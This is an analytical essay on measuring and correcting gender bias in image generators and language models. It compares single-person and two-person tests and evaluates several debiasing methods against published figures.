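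## When do single-person tests find as much bias, or more?

Image models often show extreme gender bias when they draw one person, and the groups they draw are sometimes more balanced. Language models can look almost unbiased when a question involves two people, if they are allowed to answer that there isn't enough information. These results are evidence against the claim that single-person tests systematically understate bias. But they don't refute the two-person results, because drawing a group of nurses, drawing a nurse beside a sheriff and answering a question about two strangers test different things.

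### Little room for a second person to add anything

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of lone figures. Its 3,217 prompts covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 jobs, and described "a person", or a variant such as "someone" or "a colleague", without specifying gender. Five open image models generated 200 images for each prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the figures as men or women. This labeller made one mistake on 229 single-person photographs from VisoGender.

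The percentages below are the share of pictures that showed women, averaged over the five models.

| | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90%, care work 86% | Construction 1%, woodwork 1%, installation 0% |
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, laundry 68% | Cars 8%, outdoor work on the house 5%, football 2% |

The association gap between nursing and construction is 95 points. Putting a nurse and a construction worker in the same picture could widen it by at most 5 points. For jobs like these, a single-person test already finds nearly all the bias that a two-person test could.

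These results also suggest that DALL-E 3 is unusual. Wan and Chang measured a gap of only 10 points in its images of one person, and much of the case for hidden bias in image generators depends on that small gap. DALL-E 3 drew mostly women by default, while all five models in the larger study leaned towards men.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the pictures with US labour statistics for 365 jobs. In jobs where most workers are men, the models exaggerated the male majority 79% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. In jobs where most workers are women, they exaggerated the female majority 41% to 63% of the time. Because the models defaulted to men, they strengthened the stereotype for mostly male jobs but often weakened it for mostly female ones.

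However, the researchers discarded every picture that contained both a man and a woman, which can inflate the imbalance. Suppose a model draws 200 pictures for one activity, of which 90 show a woman, 30 show a man and 80 show one of each. Women make up 75% of the people shown if the mixed pictures are excluded, but 61% if they are included.

The effect on the job results must be small, because 94% of those pictures passed all the filters. Only 62% of the activity pictures did. Some of the rest showed nobody, or nobody whose gender was clear, but others would have shown a man and a woman together, and in those a model might have shown the woman feeding the baby while the man watched television.

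Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, found a similar default towards men in an older model, Stable Diffusion XL. They generated many portraits for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a felon", and combined each set into one composite face by lining up the eyes and taking the median colour at each pixel. Software classed only six of the 40 faces as women, including the nurse, the receptionist and the social worker.

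A composite shows who is in the majority but not by how much. A model that draws men 60% of the time and one that draws them 95% of the time could produce nearly the same face. So the portraits show that a single-person test can find stereotypes, but they can't show whether the bias is larger or smaller than in pairs.

### More detail instead of more people

Adding detail to a prompt about one person can reveal a bias that a plain prompt doesn't. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write prompts that didn't mention gender. Classifiers that read the image model's internal activity steered the wording towards phrases that would produce more men or more women. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

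They also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. With ordinary prompts about jobs, 49% of its figures were men, so it looked balanced. The share rose to 59% with prompts that the language model wrote without steering, and to 76% with steered prompts. This resembles hidden bias, but it appeared in a single-person test.

The search looks for the worst prompts, so 76% doesn't describe typical use. Comparing a steered prompt about one person with an ordinary prompt about two would also be unfair. But the result suggests a control that two-person tests lack. A prompt for a carpenter on the left and a nurse on the right has both more people and more detail than a prompt for one carpenter. Researchers could add a third prompt, with a carpenter on the left and a ladder on the right. If that also changed the carpenter's gender, the extra detail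 would be part of the explanation.

### Lone programmers and mixed teams

The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from Entezami and colleagues, who generated pictures for software courses. They took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of four courses at three American universities, choosing topics likely to produce pictures of people. GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 each generated ten pictures per prompt. Two annotators labelled everyone in the pictures, and the researchers then sorted the pictures by the number of people in them.

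Adding up their counts for each topic gives these shares:

| Model and type of picture | People | Men | Women | Gender unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, one person | 134 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT Image 2, several people | 460 | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Imagen 4, one person | 114 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Imagen 4, several people | 788 | 64% | 20% | 16% |

For GPT Image 2, the difference is striking. Lone figures were nearly all men, and in groups there was no significant preference for men.

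Imagen 4 is a weaker example of a single-person test finding more bias. Entezami and colleagues compared men with everyone else and found a much smaller preference for men in groups than in images of one person. But men's share fell mostly because the groups included more figures whose gender the annotators couldn't identify. Women's share rose by only 4 points, and the groups still contained more than three men for every woman.

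The single-person and multi-person pictures also came largely from different prompts. GPT Image 2 drew one person in every picture about debugging, databases, testing or interface design, and several people in every picture about collaborative programming, management or workplace culture. A model might draw more women managing than debugging regardless of how many people are in the picture.

GPT Image 2 produced pictures of both lone figures and groups for only two topics, and the results differed. For the use of AI, all ten lone figures were men, while the groups had 22 men and 17 women. For individual programming, all 64 lone figures were men, and the groups had eight men, four people of unclear gender and no identifiable women. Imagen 4's ten lone figures for the use of AI were all women, but women made up only 25% of the people in its groups on that topic.

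Pictures of only one person also showed a link between gender and role. GPT Image 2 drew women in nine of its 20 pictures about interface design and in none of the other 114. This matches the team experiment in the same study, where language models assigned women to interface design more often than they assigned men. Twenty pictures are too few to measure the link well.

A better comparison would fix the number of people in advance. The researchers could ask for one engineer debugging a project and for three, and do the same for every topic.

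### Three nurses, or a nurse and a sheriff

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön fixed the number of people in each picture but gave them all the same job. In their example pictures from FLUX.1-Dev, nurses, housekeepers, sheriffs and construction workers all stayed stereotyped in groups of two, three and four. They conclude that the wording of the prompt, not the number of people, causes the stereotype.

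Their evidence for this is thin. They give a few illustrations, none of which shows a person alone. A stereotype could stay the same from two people to four and still differ between one and two. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their explanation elsewhere in the paper that stereotypes in group pictures come from features leaking between figures.

The results for 30 other jobs are more informative. Before any correction, one gender made up 100% of the drivers, 99% of the CEOs and farmers, and 97% of the clerks. The most even split was 54% to 46%, for assistants and counsellors. The published measure doesn't show which gender was in the majority. If men were the majority overall and in each of the 15 male-typed jobs, then women were about 6% of the people in male-typed jobs and 33% of those in female-typed jobs. The association gap in groups would then be 27 or 28 points, but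 there is no figure for lone people to compare it with.

The same tendency in a model can have opposite effects on groups with one job and pairs with contrasting jobs. Suppose a model draws 80% of lone nurses and 20% of lone sheriffs as women, a gap of 60 percentage points. The table shows what happens if the model chooses each person's gender independently at those rates, and what happens if it always draws one man and one woman.

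| Picture | Gap if genders are independent | Gap if every pair is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two nurses, or two sheriffs | 60 points | 0 points |
| A nurse and a sheriff | 60 points | 88 points |

If every pair has one man and one woman, half the nurses in pairs of nurses are women, and so are half the sheriffs in pairs of sheriffs, so these pairs show no link between gender and job. When a nurse and a sheriff share the picture, only two arrangements are possible, and the stereotyped one, a female nurse with a male sheriff, is 16 times as likely as its reverse (0.64 against 0.04).

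A preference for mixed groups could therefore make a model look fairer in one test and more biased in the other. Such a preference may explain why DALL-E 3's contrasting pairs in the Paired Stereotype Test were so stereotyped while GPT Image 2's software teams were so balanced. OpenAI, which made both models, deliberately had DALL-E 3 portray groups more diversely. It is unclear whether OpenAI did the same for GPT Image 2, but doing so would produce this pattern.

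Same-job groups also contain no contrasting jobs for the model to assign, so they are closer to several single-person tests in one picture than to a test of role assignment.

### Two people and a way out

For language models, the clearest counterexample is a test that names two people and finds very little bias. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of 58,492 questions about stereotypes. The questions are built from short texts with two slots for people from different groups.

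In an invented example of the design, Anna and Tom are waiting at a garage, and the question is who knows how to repair the engine. The possible answers are Anna, Tom and "not enough information". In the ambiguous version, the third answer is correct. The clear version adds that Anna rebuilt the engine last week while Tom was on holiday, so the answer is Anna. The ambiguous version tests whether a model uses a stereotype to fill a gap in the evidence, and the clear version tests whether a stereotype can override the evidence.

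When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions from the set, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. But in their workshop scenario, it put the man in charge of the work-related workshop in 86% of its decisions. Both tests involved two people, so adding a second person is not enough to bring out a large bias.

One obvious difference between the tests is whether they offer a way to decline. In the workshop scenario, the prompt asked who should lead which workshop and offered no neutral answer. Models could still refuse, and did so in about 20% of tests across all eight models and 21 stereotypes, but refusing meant ignoring the request. In BBQ, declining is one of the listed answers, and it is the correct one.

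A neutral option may not be enough, though. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, models that could declare a tie between two texts rarely did. BBQ's ambiguous questions are about facts missing from the text, so declining to answer is easy to justify. A request to recommend someone gives no such reason to decline, because either person could lead either workshop. BBQ has also been public since 2021, so developers may have trained models to handle questions like these.

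Researchers could help separate these explanations by adding "either person could lead either workshop" to the possible answers in the workshop scenario and removing "not enough information" from the ambiguous BBQ questions. If GPT-4 then gave neutral answers about the workshops and stereotyped answers about the engine, the answer options would be the main cause.

The 98% also calls for caution, partly because it isn't a result for gender alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) reports that only 5,672 of the questions are about gender identity, with another 15,960 about race and gender together. A high rate of declining can also hide a strong preference, since a model might follow the stereotype in every question it does answer. This matters little to users who can leave a question open, but the preference might show when they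 insist on a choice.

Scores for newer models are hard to interpret. AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, describes a BBQ evaluation of GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, that measured the percentage of correct answers. A single percentage for ambiguous and clear questions would mix two kinds of error: guessing when the text gives no answer and declining to answer when it does. Only guessing would suggest that the model fills gaps with stereotypes. As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains, BBQ's designers proposed separate accuracy and bias scores for the two kinds of question, which avoids this problem.

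Developers still use BBQ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes it among the bias evaluations in one of its system cards. The bias section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 opens with a "first person fairness" evaluation, a single-person test that measures how a chatbot treats its own user. BBQ involves two people but allows a neutral answer. Neither test makes the model divide roles between a man and a woman, so a good score on both would leave that kind of bias untested.

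### Which test resembles real use?

Supporters of two-person tests can reply that real requests often involve several people, so a bias that appears only in pairs matters more than a balanced score on single-person tests. Their argument depends on whether the tests predict what models do in ordinary use.

Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three artificial tests of the link between gender and jobs, taken from earlier research, with three more realistic counterparts that they built. In the realistic tests, models wrote children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Across seven language models, the artificial results didn't correspond to the realistic ones. Choosing the least biased model on an artificial test identified the least biased model on a realistic test no more often than chance, or about one time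 in seven.

A correlation across seven models has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to rank models by a short test, whether it has one person or two.

Two-person tests aren't automatically more realistic. Describing an imaginary user is a realistic task that involves only one person, while deciding which of two people should get which workshop is artificial. Finding a larger bias doesn't make a test more realistic either. To show that two-person tests are better, researchers would need to find that these tests predict the bias in stories, lesson materials or advice more accurately than single-person tests do.

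Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people's real requests involve more than one person. Ding and colleagues point out that users may combine several figures in one picture, but they didn't measure how often this happens. The software-course pictures are only a rough guide to one narrow use, but about half of them showed one person (134 of 250 for GPT Image 2 and 114 of 250 for Imagen 4), and most of the others showed a group.

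The number of people in a picture depends on the model as well as the request. Given the same prompts about individual programming, GPT Image 2 drew 64 people alone and 12 in groups, while Imagen 4 drew 48 alone and 94 in groups. A count of real requests would therefore have to include the resulting pictures. Companies that run image generators could make such a count from a sample of their own records, noting how many people appear, whether their roles differ and whether the user specified anyone's gender.

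## Do fixes that work for one person work for two?

A single-person correction can also test what causes bias in pairs. If a second person only makes an existing link between gender and role easier to see, a correction that removes the link with one person should also remove it with two. If pairs bring out a separate bias, that bias should remain. So far, single-person corrections have carried over to people who share a job, although some make everyone in the picture alike. For contrasting roles, such as a CEO beside an assistant, researchers seem to have tested only corrections designed for pairs.

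### A correction trained on single faces

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether a fix for images of one person also works for images of several. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate single faces for 1,000 occupations, used classifiers to label gender and race, and adjusted the part of the model that interprets prompts so that the groups would appear equally often. They then tested the model on 50 other occupations, first with prompts for one person and then with prompts for two or three people with the same job.

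Their gender score is the difference between the shares of men and women for each occupation, ignoring its direction and averaged over occupations. Zero means an even split, and 1 means that every occupation has only one gender. These are the results for the version corrected for gender and race together:

| Prompt and faces counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Two people, largest face | 0.46 | 0.26 |
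| Two people, all faces | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Three people, largest face | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Three people, all faces | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The correction also worked for two people, though less completely. The rows for the largest face are the better test, because a model that always drew one man and one woman would show zero imbalance across all faces even if the man always stood in front. Before the correction, the imbalance was smaller with two people than with one, contrary to the prediction that bias would be larger with two.

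Adding detail to the prompt also weakened the correction, at least as much as adding a second person did. When Shen and colleagues tested the corrected model on 40 prompts taken from real picture captions, such as one about a hotel bartender making a mint julep, it scored 0.32. If a fix works less well on pairs, the cause may therefore be that any unfamiliar prompt weakens it.

### Everyone at once, or one by one

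Other corrections leave the model unchanged and alter its instructions while it generates an image. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), an earlier paper by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, edits the list of numbers that an image generator converts a prompt into. Subtracting the numbers for "doctor" from those for "female doctor", and averaging such differences over ten professions, gives a direction that stands for "female". Adding this direction to the numbers for "mechanic" makes the model more likely to draw a woman. To balance a set of pictures, the method picks a direction at random for each picture.

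With one person per picture, this fix worked very well on FLUX.1-Dev. On a scale where 0 means only one gender and 1 means an even split, the score rose from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics and from 0.00 to 0.95 for nurses. It worked less well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where the score for flight attendants was only 0.39.

But the added direction affects the whole picture. Suppose a model draws only women when asked for three nurses. If the method chooses "male" for half of 100 pictures, it produces 50 pictures of three men and 50 of three women. Half of the nurses are men, but no picture contains both a man and a woman. Choosing each nurse's gender separately would also give an even split on average, but only about a quarter of the pictures would show a single gender.

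If the whole-picture method were applied to a CEO and an assistant, both could be women in half of the pictures and men in the other half. This would remove the stereotype and reduce the association gap to zero, but no picture would show a man and a woman together.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön designed Spatially Gated Steering to treat each person separately. The model starts drawing normally, and at an early step a small detector uses its internal attention patterns to find each person's outline. The method then randomly assigns each person one of eight combinations of gender and race. For the next several steps, it calculates how steering toward each person's assigned combination would change the picture, and applies that change only inside that person's outline. With two people, this raises the drawing time from 7.8 to 12.3 seconds.

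They compared the methods on pictures of two to four people with the same job. Diversity is 0 if everyone in a picture has the same gender and race, and 1 if the people are as varied as possible. Skew is measured over all the pictures. It is 0 if demographic groups are balanced and 1 if only one appears.

| Model and correction | Diversity within pictures | Race skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
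| FLUX.1-Dev, none | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| FLUX.1-Dev, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| FLUX.1-Dev, Spatially Gated Steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, none | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Spatially Gated Steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 |

Embedding Arithmetic improved the averages but made the people within each picture more alike, as expected from the nurse example. FairImagen, another whole-picture method, avoided this trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where it lowered race skew to 0.385 and gender skew to 0.293 and left diversity almost unchanged at 0.539. On FLUX.1-Dev it had little effect. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön had to rebuild FairImagen and two other methods for these newer models, so the results may not reflect how well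 the originals work.

Spatially Gated Steering greatly increased diversity, but the measure combines gender and race, so two men of different races get the full score of 1. Gender skew on FLUX.1-Dev fell only from 0.608 to 0.504, so the more common gender's share dropped from 80% to 75%. For CEOs, race skew fell from 0.907 to 0.288, but gender skew stayed at 0.987, which means almost all of them were the same gender. Among the 30 jobs, gender skew fell for 24 and rose for five, including lawyers and accountants.

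These gender figures may not count every person. Each job had 150 pictures, each with at least two people. All 60 values in the job-by-job results are multiples of 1/75, which is what 150 labels would give. The researchers therefore seem to have used one gender label per picture, although they describe counting all the faces. A picture of a male CEO and a female CEO might then count as male. The same doubt applies to the figures for uncorrected groups.

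### Would random assignment break up the CEO and the assistant?

Everyone in each group had the same job in this experiment, so the results don't show whether Spatially Gated Steering would remove a stereotyped division of roles. In principle it should, because it chooses each person's gender at random, without having to identify which one is the CEO. If it always succeeded, a quarter of the pictures would show a male CEO with a female assistant, a quarter would show the reverse, and half would show two people of the same gender, so the association gap would be zero.

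In practice, the method produced the assigned gender 75% of the time in one test on pictures of two people and 90% in another. If the failures were equally common for men and women in each role, the gap would still be zero. But if every failure left a person with the stereotyped gender, the gap would be twice the failure rate, or about 50 points in the first test and 21 in the second. A 50-point gap is as large as the one in DALL-E 3's uncorrected pairs.

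Failures probably lean towards the stereotype. When Sambandham and Schön applied their directions to single portraits, they had to apply them about twice as strongly to turn a nurse into a man as to turn a carpenter into a woman. A stereotype that is hard to change for one job could therefore remain in a pair even if the method had no particular difficulty with pairs.

Random assignment also ignores what the user wants. A request for four male doctors would still produce a mixture, as the researchers acknowledge.

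### Asking for fairness

Wan and Chang tested corrections on contrasting roles. They first added a clause to the prompt, adapted from earlier work on image generators, stating that anyone can hold either job "irrespective of their gender". They tried it on the five most stereotyped jobs of each type. The Stereotype Score, which equals the association gap, fell from 92 to 26, meaning that the share of figures who fitted the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%.

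For rank, the same approach changed the score from 18.98 to −11.12, so women held the higher position more often than men. Wan and Chang call this overshooting and warn that simple fairness prompts can create the opposite bias. The 30-point change is too large to be due to chance, but the reversal could be due to chance. If they used 216 pictures, as in the uncorrected test, the 95% confidence interval for the new score runs from about −24 to 2, which includes zero.

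The result for jobs is uncertain too. Pairing the ten jobs in every combination and both orders would take only 50 pictures, which gives an interval from about −1 to 53. Those jobs were also chosen for their high scores, so a second set of pictures would probably have scored somewhat lower even without the extra clause.

Their second correction, FairCritic, uses feedback instead of a fixed sentence. DALL-E 3 first draws several pictures separately, and a version of GPT-4 that can read images then checks them together for bias. If it finds any, it writes specific advice, for example to increase "role diversity", and DALL-E 3 draws new pictures with that advice added to the request. The cycle can repeat, but Wan and Chang stopped after one round to save computing time.

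| Roles | No correction | FairCritic |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 47.38 | 2.00 |
| All ranks | 18.98 | 5.09 |
| High positions only | 20.38 | −1.96 |
| Low positions only | 17.60 | 11.40 |

Wan and Chang describe the outcome as "near-perfect fairness" in the abstract of their published paper. That description fits the average for jobs. In low positions, about 56% of the figures were still women, although with 216 pictures a score of 11.40 could be due to chance. Wan and Chang report only averages for FairCritic, so a job that overcorrected could have cancelled out one that remained stereotyped.

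The experiment also doesn't show that FairCritic is better than the fairness prompt. For rank, the two corrected scores are 16 points apart, which is within the margin of error for two sets of 216 pictures. For jobs, the experiment tested the fairness prompt only on the ten hardest cases.

Both corrections show that DALL-E 3 could draw a woman as the boss beside a male subordinate. The stereotype came from how the system filled in details the user left open. But the corrections don't show which part of the system filled them in, because the fairness clause could have worked through GPT-4's prompt rewriting.

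### Correcting stories about a man and a woman

The results are much weaker in stories. Xu and Wang tried two corrections on the six models in their GENRES benchmark. The first was a set of fairness instructions, given before the model wrote anything, to let both characters make decisions, give each a range of emotions and both strengths and weaknesses, and avoid assigning roles by gender.

The second fix was repeated critique and revision. A judging model read the finished story and answered four questions about whether both characters took important actions, received similar attention, showed varied emotions, and had strengths and limitations. If any answer was no, it suggested small edits, and the model that wrote the story revised it. This continued for up to three rounds.

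Xu and Wang conclude that both methods reduced bias in character profiles and narrative framing "across all models", while agency, status and emotion were harder to change. Their numbers only partly support this. The table shows how many of the six models had a smaller or larger gender gap under each method, and omits models whose value didn't change. The counts are based on the published values because some of the printed arrows contradict them.

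| Gap | Fairness instructions: smaller / larger | Critique and revision: smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Positive score | 5 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| Depth | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| Main character | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| Status | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Grammatical agency | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Emotion words | 3 / 2 | 2 / 4 |
| Positive sentences | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

With fairness instructions, GPT-4o's warmth gap grew slightly, Phi-4 made women the main character even more often, and Gemini's gap in depth increased. The status gap narrowed for most models, although the researchers group status with the measures that resisted fixes. GPT-4o's status gap fell from 13.1 points to 7.2 with fairness instructions and to 9.1 with critique and revision, but it still favoured women.

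Many of the improvements were also tiny. Among GPT-4o's stories with a clear main character, that character was the woman in 63% before the fairness instructions and 62% after. The largest improvements were on measures described in the summary as resistant. Gemini had made men the grammatical subject 0.97 more times per story than women, and the instructions cut this gap to 0.38. Its surplus of emotion words for men fell from 4.6 to 1.2.

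The effects may be small partly because the critic was given one story at a time. It could detect that Emma did more than Liam, but not that women took the lead in most of the stories. FairCritic's judge was given several pictures at once, so it could detect patterns across them. Also, none of the four questions covered warmth or rank.

The corrections also weren't aimed only at gender. Advice to balance the characters should make two women in a story more equal too. Running the corrections on the same-gender pairs in GENRES would show whether they reduce gender bias specifically or make any two characters more equal.

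### What would identify the cause?

A successful correction doesn't by itself show where a bias came from. Telling a model to vary who gets which role could work whether the stereotype already appeared with one person, arose only with two, or came from a step that rewrites the prompt. Neither Wan and Chang nor Xu and Wang reported results for their correction on prompts about one person, so their results don't show whether the same change would have reduced bias there.

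A correction's failure on pairs can also mislead, because the correction might be fragile in general. For example, Plitsis and colleagues unbalanced the retrained Stable Diffusion model with more detailed prompts about one person.

The more informative experiment would take a model corrected only on single people, such as the one Shen and colleagues made, and give it the prompts from the Paired Stereotype Test. Their results allow a rough prediction. If the imbalance in every job follows the stereotype and is equally strong, the gap for lone figures is 67 points before the correction and 16 after it. If the model always drew one man and one woman and nothing else changed, the gaps in pairs would be about 92 and 31 points. A gap near 31 in the corrected model would support the idea that pairs only magnify the bias found in single-person tests. A gap that stayed at 60 or 70 would point to a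 separate link between gender and role, unless equally detailed prompts about one person also brought the bias back.
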